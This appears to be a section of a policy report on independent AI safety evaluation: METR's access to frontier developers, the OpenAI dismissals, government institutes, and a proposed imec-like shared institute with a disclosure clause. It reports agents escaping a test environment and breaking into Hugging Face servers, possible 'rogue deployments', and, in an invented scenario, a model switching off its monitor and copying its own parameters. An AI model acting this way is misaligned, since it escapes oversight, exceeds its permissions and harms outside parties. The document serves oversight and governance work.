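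METR has nevertheless persuaded several rivals to take part in one study. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence it could publish, as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes. The companies probably would not have shown this material to one another.

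A smaller review in October 2026 had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's account of whether its models might act against people's intentions, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

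Anthropic had announced a different approach a few days earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's next assessment of Anthropic, in November, gave METR more freedom than the October review:

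| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the companies could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Their best internal models and some other non-public information | Non-public evidence that they did not approve |
| October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it |

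### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse the data.

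Much of the published case depends on an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

This estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

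METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and compares Anthropic's pace with a year earlier.

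METR could not have made this estimate from public models alone. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at those could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI in his title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

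METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

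Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of its methods could help competitors and might also speed up the race to build more capable models. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding something merely embarrassing, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Anthropic decided what to withhold from an assessment of itself, whereas in the reanalysis of the Six Cities air pollution study, the outside team kept only the participants' health records private.

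Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts might therefore still disagree about how fast Anthropic is moving even if all of it were published.

Secrecy is a particular problem because the science is so new. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standard safety claims that an auditor can simply check. A financial auditor can say that a company followed known accounting rules, but an AI evaluator that withholds its evidence is asking readers to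 trust its judgement.

METR's access improved what the public knew. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less definite (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

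METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

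Anthropic therefore let METR contradict it in public. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about the same acceleration since September and wanted the industry to slow down, so METR's main conclusion supported his argument. A finding that made Anthropic's models look more dangerous than its competitors' would be a harder test of the arrangement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

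An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

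Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had shared or with whom.

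Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

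The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Only Korbak has given contact with METR as the reason for a dismissal, and he was speaking about his own. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about how he handled information, even if talking to METR was part of his job. Imec's contracts specify which partners may see which results, and employees who work with AI evaluators need similarly clear rules.

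The dismissals could discourage others in either case. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

OpenAI did not visibly stop cooperating with METR. On 22 October METR published results, listed in its *Updates*, from three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year.

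### The British and American institutes

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Taxpayers fund it, and the first £100 million or so covered both the institute and the task force that preceded it. The American equivalent opened at the Commerce Department's NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither has to charge the companies whose models it tests.

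Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, although offending a government may harm the company more than offending a nonprofit would. Governments can help the institutes design realistic tests by giving them secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, which METR cannot easily get.

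In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Confidentiality agreements and national security limit what they can say about such tests. CAISI had more freedom with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone could download them. It published an evaluation of those models in September 2025 and did not need DeepSeek's permission.

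The British institute acts more like a research institute. It released Inspect, free software that developers and outside evaluators can use to build and run tests. It also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control, supported by partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The companies' support makes the institute somewhat less separate from the industry than its public funding suggests.

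CAISI belongs to the department that withdrew Natcast's money, and its priorities can change with the government. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give it their secrets. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations authors expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry authority as the judge of international standards.

### How the bodies measure up

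Public money and philanthropy made the outside bodies easier to start. METR and the government institutes could hire staff and develop tests before rival companies agreed on anything, much as imec did with its Flemish grant. The Forum needed only four companies to begin and had six within a year. The Standards Authority is harder to start because it wants companies to accept rules as well as share information. Meta, a Forum member, also reportedly opposes it.

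METR's study is a good sign that rivals will work with an outside body when each can negotiate its own terms, but it included only four developers, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic involved only two. None of the five bodies has an obvious way to make every important developer take part. Cohere's complaint suggests that smaller developers may not trust rules written by the three companies behind the Standards Authority.

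All these bodies need to keep secrets, and the risk of a leak grows as they gain more access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR's staff at Anthropic worked inside the company, so much of the sensitive material could stay there. Imec instead brings its partners' engineers into its own laboratory, so one team can build on several companies' work.

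METR has the most financial independence from the companies, while the government institutes have independent funding but answer to ministers. The Forum is the least independent because its members fund and govern it. This matters little when members exchange warnings about attacks, which they all want, but it would matter much more if the Forum had to publish a finding that delayed a member's product. The Standards Authority would have the same conflict of interest unless people from outside the industry controlled its board and its rules on publication.

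The 2025 exchange took only a couple of months, which no formal body could easily match. METR is also fast compared with the Health Effects Institute. It published its November assessment a week after its staff finished work at Anthropic, but its review of the July models came out the same day, almost four months after the date of those models. By then METR had tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. The government institutes have tested some models before release, when a developer can still respond to the results. The Forum's information agreement could in principle work faster than any of these, since a warning does not need a finished study.

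METR's funding looks secure for now. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times the Health Effects Institute's annual income. Its access to AI companies is less secure, because it has to negotiate that again with each one. The Forum has survived three years of fierce competition between its members, but it has not asked them for much. The British institute continued after the change of government in 2024, and the American one after the change of president in 2025, though both now have new names and a stronger emphasis on security.

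## What an institute like imec could do for AI safety research

No existing AI body runs joint research for rival developers the way imec does for chipmakers. Several authors have proposed shared institutes since 2019. Some took their ideas from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose scientists have no commercial products to protect.

### Proposals since 2019

In June 2019 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed a centre for basic AI research in Switzerland, in an article that Diplomatic Courier republished. They worried that a few large companies, mostly American and Chinese, were gaining control of AI while governments had begun to treat it as a strategic resource. They wanted the centre to be neutral between countries and partly a counterweight to the companies. It would study the risks of AI, develop norms for its use, train scientists and give leading researchers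 an attractive place to work. They did not explain in the article who would pay for the centre or why a company would let the centre study its models.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and large amounts of computing power, and would get access to models through agreements with developers. Governments, companies and civil society groups could all take part. The project would publish what it learned about safety. Its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

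Ho and colleagues were unsure that this was the best way to do safety research, because developers might refuse to give the project enough access and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful. Three of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind and one for OpenAI, companies that would have to grant that access. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that a CERN-like body would also need to see developers' training data.

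Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, proposed a much smaller organisation, a charity that would start with fewer than ten employees. It would collect unpublished safety research from its members, look for patterns and gaps, and pass on what it could. Authors would choose who saw their work, guided by four levels of secrecy. A company could keep a new method to itself for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely. Like imec's contracts, Albert's system would let rivals receive different information. But he also wanted a council on which members had influence in proportion to the research they contributed, which is closer to a consortium.

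European proposals have been more ambitious. After the president of the European Commission called for a "CERN for AI", the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, suggested organising it like ARPA, the American agency that funds risky research. In a separate paper on RAISE, a European plan for AI research, the think tank recommended a central site with its own computing power and research teams, whose tasks would include building more trustworthy general-purpose models. By building such models, the centre could end up competing with the developers whose secrets it needed.

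*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) went further and outlined a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models together. At the other extreme, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposed an institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. They would study companies, incentives and rules, and would not need access to private models, which is the hardest problem in the other plans. But such an institute could not build or run safety tests.

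Imec's contracts set out in detail what each rival contributes, receives and keeps private. They could fill a gap in the proposals by Fischer and Wenger, Ho and colleagues, and Albert, none of which mentions imec.

### An invented research programme

This example uses invented companies, amounts and results. Alder, Birch and Cedar are competing frontier developers. A neutral institute offers them a two-year programme on AI agents that try to switch off the software monitoring them. The programme costs $30 million a year, of which governments pay $15 million and each developer pays $5 million. Each developer signs its own contract and sends four engineers to work at the institute as residents. The models stay on the developers' computers, and the institute tests them over a secure connection.

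In imec's classes, R0 is the institute's own work, R1 is joint work, R1* has limits on sharing, and R2 is private to one partner. The programme's main outputs would fall into them as follows:

| Output | Who makes it | Class | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of 400 test tasks, each giving an agent a chance to switch off its monitor | The institute's staff | R0 | The institute, and all three developers under licence |
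| A monitoring tool that flags suspicious actions | The institute with residents from Alder and Birch | R1 | The institute, Alder and Birch as co-owners, and Cedar under licence |
| The results of testing each model | The institute with that model's developer | R1* | The institute and that developer |
| A version of the monitoring tool for Cedar's internal agents | The institute, in a project that Cedar pays for in full | R2 | Cedar |

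Alder brings its existing monitoring program, a simple one, as background IP. Birch and Cedar can use it as part of the new tool but get no rights to the rest of Alder's software. The test results are R1* because Alder would not submit its model if Birch could read a list of the model's faults. Imec kept its measurements of each toolmaker's insulating material from the other toolmakers for the same reason.

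In the tenth month, the institute tests a model that Birch plans to release in six weeks. The model switches off its monitor in 12 of the 400 tasks. In three of those 12, it also copies its own parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to another computer. The institute's engineers repeat the tests and get similar results.

Under imec's rules this finding would stay private. As an R1* result, it would be available only to the institute and Birch. If Birch had ordered the tests as a private project, the finding would be R2, and the institute could not use it to improve its other tests. If the institute's staff had done all the work, the institute would own the finding as R0, but its contract would still protect confidential information about an unreleased model. An R0 licence would also give only the partners a right to use the result, and would not oblige the institute to tell the public.

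The institute could try to warn Alder and Cedar without naming Birch. But Alder would know that the warning did not concern its own model, so it would have only Birch and Cedar to suspect. In a programme with two developers, the one that received an anonymous warning would know at once that it concerned the other.

Secrecy did less harm in imec's work on insulating materials because chipmakers test a material before they buy it, and a poor one mainly costs the companies money. People outside Birch cannot test an unreleased model, but they may be harmed if it escapes control.

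### A clause that would require disclosure

The three contracts would need an additional clause, and the developers would have to accept it before the first test. A draft might read:

1. A serious finding is evidence that a developer's model could help someone cause mass casualties or could escape its developer's control. The institute must have obtained the result at least twice.
2. The institute tells the developer within one day. The developer has seven days to respond.
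3. A panel of five outside experts then has three days to decide whether the evidence meets the definition. No panel member may work for a developer, own its shares or receive money from it.
4. If the evidence meets the definition, the institute informs a named government agency within one day. It also gives the other developers enough information to check their own models.
5. The institute publishes the finding and its methods within 60 days, or by the day the developer releases the model if that comes sooner. The panel may remove trade secrets and details that would help someone cause harm, but it must state what kinds of information it removed.
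6. These rules override the limits on sharing R1* and R2 results. If the developer leaves the programme, they still apply to tests that the institute has already begun.

In the example, Alder, Cedar and the agency would hear about the problem by the twelfth day, thirty days before Birch's planned release. Birch could use the time to fix the model. It could also go ahead with the release, but its customers would read about the finding the same day.

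The panel is necessary because the institute's managers would want Birch to renew its contract, so they would have a reason to play down the problem. The Health Effects Institute uses a separate review committee partly for such reasons. Giving the panel control of redactions also avoids the weakness of METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic chose the redactions.

Under Albert's proposal, by contrast, his organisation could restrict a paper further if it thought the contents were dangerous, but could never share it more widely without the author's approval. That rule is sensible for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it would also let a company veto the wider sharing of evidence that its own model is dangerous.

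The main objection to the clause is that developers might refuse to sign it. A developer gains from joining only if

*V* − *F* > *qD*.

Here *V* is the value of the shared tools to the developer, *F* is its fee, *q* is the probability that the programme produces a serious finding the developer could otherwise have kept private, and *D* is what disclosure would cost the developer in delays and lost customers. Suppose the tools are worth $25 million to Birch, its fees come to $10 million over two years, and *q* is 5 percent. Birch gains only if disclosure would cost it less than $300 million, and a few weeks' delay to a leading model could plausibly cost more.

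The institute could reduce *D* by defining serious findings narrowly and giving developers time to fix a model before publication. A government could do more by requiring developers to report such findings, no matter who makes them. A developer that joined would then reveal little that it could lawfully have kept secret, so *q* would fall close to zero. Without such a law, some developers would probably run their most worrying tests in-house, or submit only models they already believed to be safe. The contract would therefore also have to specify which models the institute may test, including the most capable ones the developer uses internally.

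### What separate contracts could achieve

An institute could begin with two developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models, and an institute could make that exchange a regular programme without waiting for Google or Meta to agree. Two developers are too few to set a common standard, and each could easily guess the other's results. But a third could join later by signing one more contract, without the first two having to renegotiate theirs.

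Separate contracts with an institute could also survive a quarrel between companies. After Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, any further safety tests depended on a competitor's goodwill. If each company had given access to an institute, neither could have ended the other's part in the programme. Felstead prefers direct cooperation between developers for some work, because he thinks it allows deeper collaboration and a more practical exchange of skills than an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum. But imec is also an intermediary, and engineers from rival chipmakers work in its laboratory every day. The Forum's cooperation may be shallow because it has no laboratory, rather than because it is an intermediary.

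An institute with its own researchers would also be less vulnerable to deliberately false research than a body that only collects its members' papers. Albert warns that a developer could submit such research to send its rivals in the wrong direction. He suggests checking submissions without revealing their technical details, which would be difficult. The institute's own engineers would do much of the research, and residents from several companies could watch them.

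The institute can store each developer's results separately, but its engineers will remember what they saw in Birch's model when they test Alder's. Imec has the same problem and must rely on its staff's discretion. The problem may be worse for AI, because one sentence about a successful training method could save a rival months of work, whereas a chipmaker that hears about a manufacturing recipe still needs the machines and practice to use it.

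The institute would also have to hire and keep excellent researchers. Felstead cites a report that Meta recruited one researcher from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, which no public body can match and which would fund the Technology Policy Institute's proposed centre for over sixteen years. Ho and colleagues hoped that an international project's reputation, computing power and access to models would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Some researchers do accept lower pay for independence and the freedom to publish, as METR's existence suggests. An institute would probably still lose many of its best people to the developers, but it would retain more of its knowledge than a consortium whose engineers return to their employers after two years.

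### Where imec's advantages do not transfer

An AI safety institute would bargain from a much weaker position than imec does. Imec can offer chipmakers a production line and new machines that they want to try before buying, whereas frontier AI developers already own the models and most of the computing power. Belfield expected the cost of training a leading model to reach tens of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise. If a developer withdrew its model, the institute could not build a replacement.

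Such an institute could still do work that no developer can do alone, such as comparing several rivals' models on the same tests. Some tools are also useful only if a neutral body controls them. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. If developers ever agreed to slow down, each would want to check that the others had done so and would not trust a rival's software for this.

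A government could give the institute more power. Belfield proposes that companies should have to follow safety rules to get large numbers of advanced AI chips, and those rules could require tests by an outside institute. Developers would then need the institute, much as chipmakers need imec's equipment. But this role would make the institute partly a regulator, and engineers might speak less freely to staff who could delay their company's next model.

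Another difficulty is that imec works years ahead of the market, while a set of AI tests can become too easy within months. Albert's exclusive period of up to 18 months might outlast the model for which a company developed the method. An institute could plan for this by separating work that ages quickly from work that lasts. Secure connections for outside testers, monitoring software and ways to test a model that recognises when it is being tested should remain useful across several generations of models. Individual test tasks would need constant replacement, so contracts for them should probably last six months rather than several years.

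AI could speed up the institute's own research. Albert proposes an automated system, supervised by people, in which one part finds weaknesses and suggests solutions, another tests these in simulations, and a third uses the results to improve the system. This might let a small staff keep up with much larger companies, but the developers would own the best models for the job. If the institute relied on Birch's model to find that model's own faults, it would have good reason to distrust the results.

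The risk that shared safety research will make rivals' models more capable varies by subject. Albert thinks researchers can share ethical frameworks and formal languages for describing safe behaviour with little commercial risk. Methods for looking inside a model or testing its reliability reveal more, and methods for supervising very capable models may reveal how a company designs and trains them. The institute in the example works on tests and monitors, which avoids most of the last group. Even tests can do harm, because a developer could train its model on the tasks until it passed without becoming any safer. The institute should therefore keep some of its 400 tasks secret from all three partners, which is a tighter restriction than imec normally puts on R0.

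An institute that held copies of several companies' models would attract thieves. Ho and colleagues point out that people with access could steal a model's parameters, imitate the model by studying its answers, or learn enough about its design to build a similar one. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A shared institute would need better security than any AI company had then.

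The institute does not have to hold those copies. Ho and colleagues explain that researchers can develop many tests through the same kind of access that ordinary customers have. Studying a model's inner workings requires its parameters, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough. Hackers and foreign governments would still want the institute's record of the weaknesses it had found in several leading models. Storing each developer's record at that developer's own site would reduce the damage from a single theft but would slow comparisons.

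The last danger is that developers will cut their own safety teams once an institute does part of the work, as Sematech's members may have cut their own research. Albert hopes that membership of his organisation would encourage companies to do more safety research, but gives no evidence. Ho and colleagues suggest letting safety researchers hold posts at both a company and the institute. Residents would serve a similar purpose. A contract could also require each developer to keep a minimum number of safety staff, though a company could comply by changing people's job titles.

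Safety teams inside companies see problems early and can change how a model is trained, which an institute cannot do. If an institute led developers to halve these teams, it could easily leave the public worse off, even if its own research was good. Researchers could check whether developers were cutting safety staff by recording the number and seniority of those staff before the programme began and publishing the figures every year.

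### Choosing a host country

Imec had no big Belgian chipmaker to favour, but most countries with the expertise and money for an AI safety institute have an AI developer of their own. The United States has most of the leading ones, China has DeepSeek and several others, France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it, so British ministers have less reason to protect it than they would have to protect a British-owned company. Britain also has a government institute that already tests unreleased models.

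Switzerland is the candidate with the most detailed case. Fischer and Wenger mention its political neutrality, stability, technical universities and experience bringing different groups together. Fischer, who works at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, also told Swissinfo that the United Nations has its European headquarters there. These are better reasons to hold a diplomatic conference in Geneva than for a company to send its secrets there, because Swiss neutrality would not stop Washington from restricting American developers' work with the institute. American rules restricted imec's work with Chinese firms in the same way.

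Singapore has no leading developer either, and it hosted the conference behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), where AI scientists from several parts of the world met to agree on what to study. Scientists from rival countries might feel comfortable working there, but getting an American and a Chinese company to submit their models to the same laboratory would be much harder than agreeing on research topics.

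A host country without an AI developer of its own also has less power if its partners leave. The Egmont Institute's *Semiconductors and Statecraft* argues that Belgium's dependence on imec leaves the country exposed, because it has excellent research but little manufacturing. Switzerland or Singapore would be in a similar position if it hosted an AI institute. It would pay for the buildings and staff, but companies in California would decide whether the institute had anything to test.

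Distance from members matters too. Albert wanted offices in the San Francisco Bay Area because most of his potential members were there. If developers keep their models on their own computers, many of the institute's engineers may have to work at the companies anyway. A reasonable compromise would put the legal headquarters, the disclosure panel and the shared research in Switzerland or Singapore, with small test teams in California and London. The American government would still have authority over the Californian team, but a foreign headquarters would make it harder for one government to close the whole institute, as the US Commerce Department in effect did with Natcast.

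The country where an institute is based probably matters less than its mix of funders. An institute in London funded by six governments could be more independent than one in Geneva that depended on a single American donor.

### Antitrust law

The two forms would carry different risks under American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A members' consortium is itself an agreement among competitors, but the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give it some protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts must weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harms, and that successful plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses rather than three times as much. An institute would sign a separate contract with each developer, which should make an illegal agreement between rivals harder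 to prove, though Felstead does not discuss this arrangement. Courts can still find a conspiracy if competitors use a common partner to coordinate prices or release dates, so the institute should never pass on such information. Neither form would make a joint pause in development legally safe, because the Act does not protect agreements to restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to allow narrow, temporary pauses for safety. Until it does, the disclosure clause should leave each developer to decide alone whether to delay a model.

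### A mixed design

A neutral institute and a members' body could divide the work. The institute would develop the tests, run them and publish serious findings, because developers should not decide whether the public hears about dangers in their own models. The members' body, which could be the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would get developers to promise to use the tests before each release, since an institute cannot make that promise for them. It would also pass on urgent warnings about attacks.

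Such a design would need several conditions:

- Governments and foundations in more than one country pay at least half of the institute's basic costs, and no developer pays more than a tenth.
- Developers accept the disclosure clause before testing begins, and it covers their most capable internal models.
- Models stay on the developers' computers.
- Each developer keeps its own safety team and sends some of its members to the institute.
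- A regulator or large customers rely on the test results, so that staying away costs a developer something.

The limit of a tenth would be hard to meet at first. In the invented programme each developer pays a sixth of the cost, so governments would have to raise their share from $15 million to at least $21 million a year. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the institute cannot create demand for its results on its own.

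Two developers could begin before all the conditions are in place. For the first six months, the institute could test only models already on the market and publish everything it found. The companies would risk few secrets, and the institute could show that it treated them equally and kept its connections secure. It could then ask for access to unreleased models, with the disclosure clause in force from the first day. If both companies refused the clause, the institute could still build shared tests and monitoring tools, but governments should not count on it to warn them about a dangerous model.
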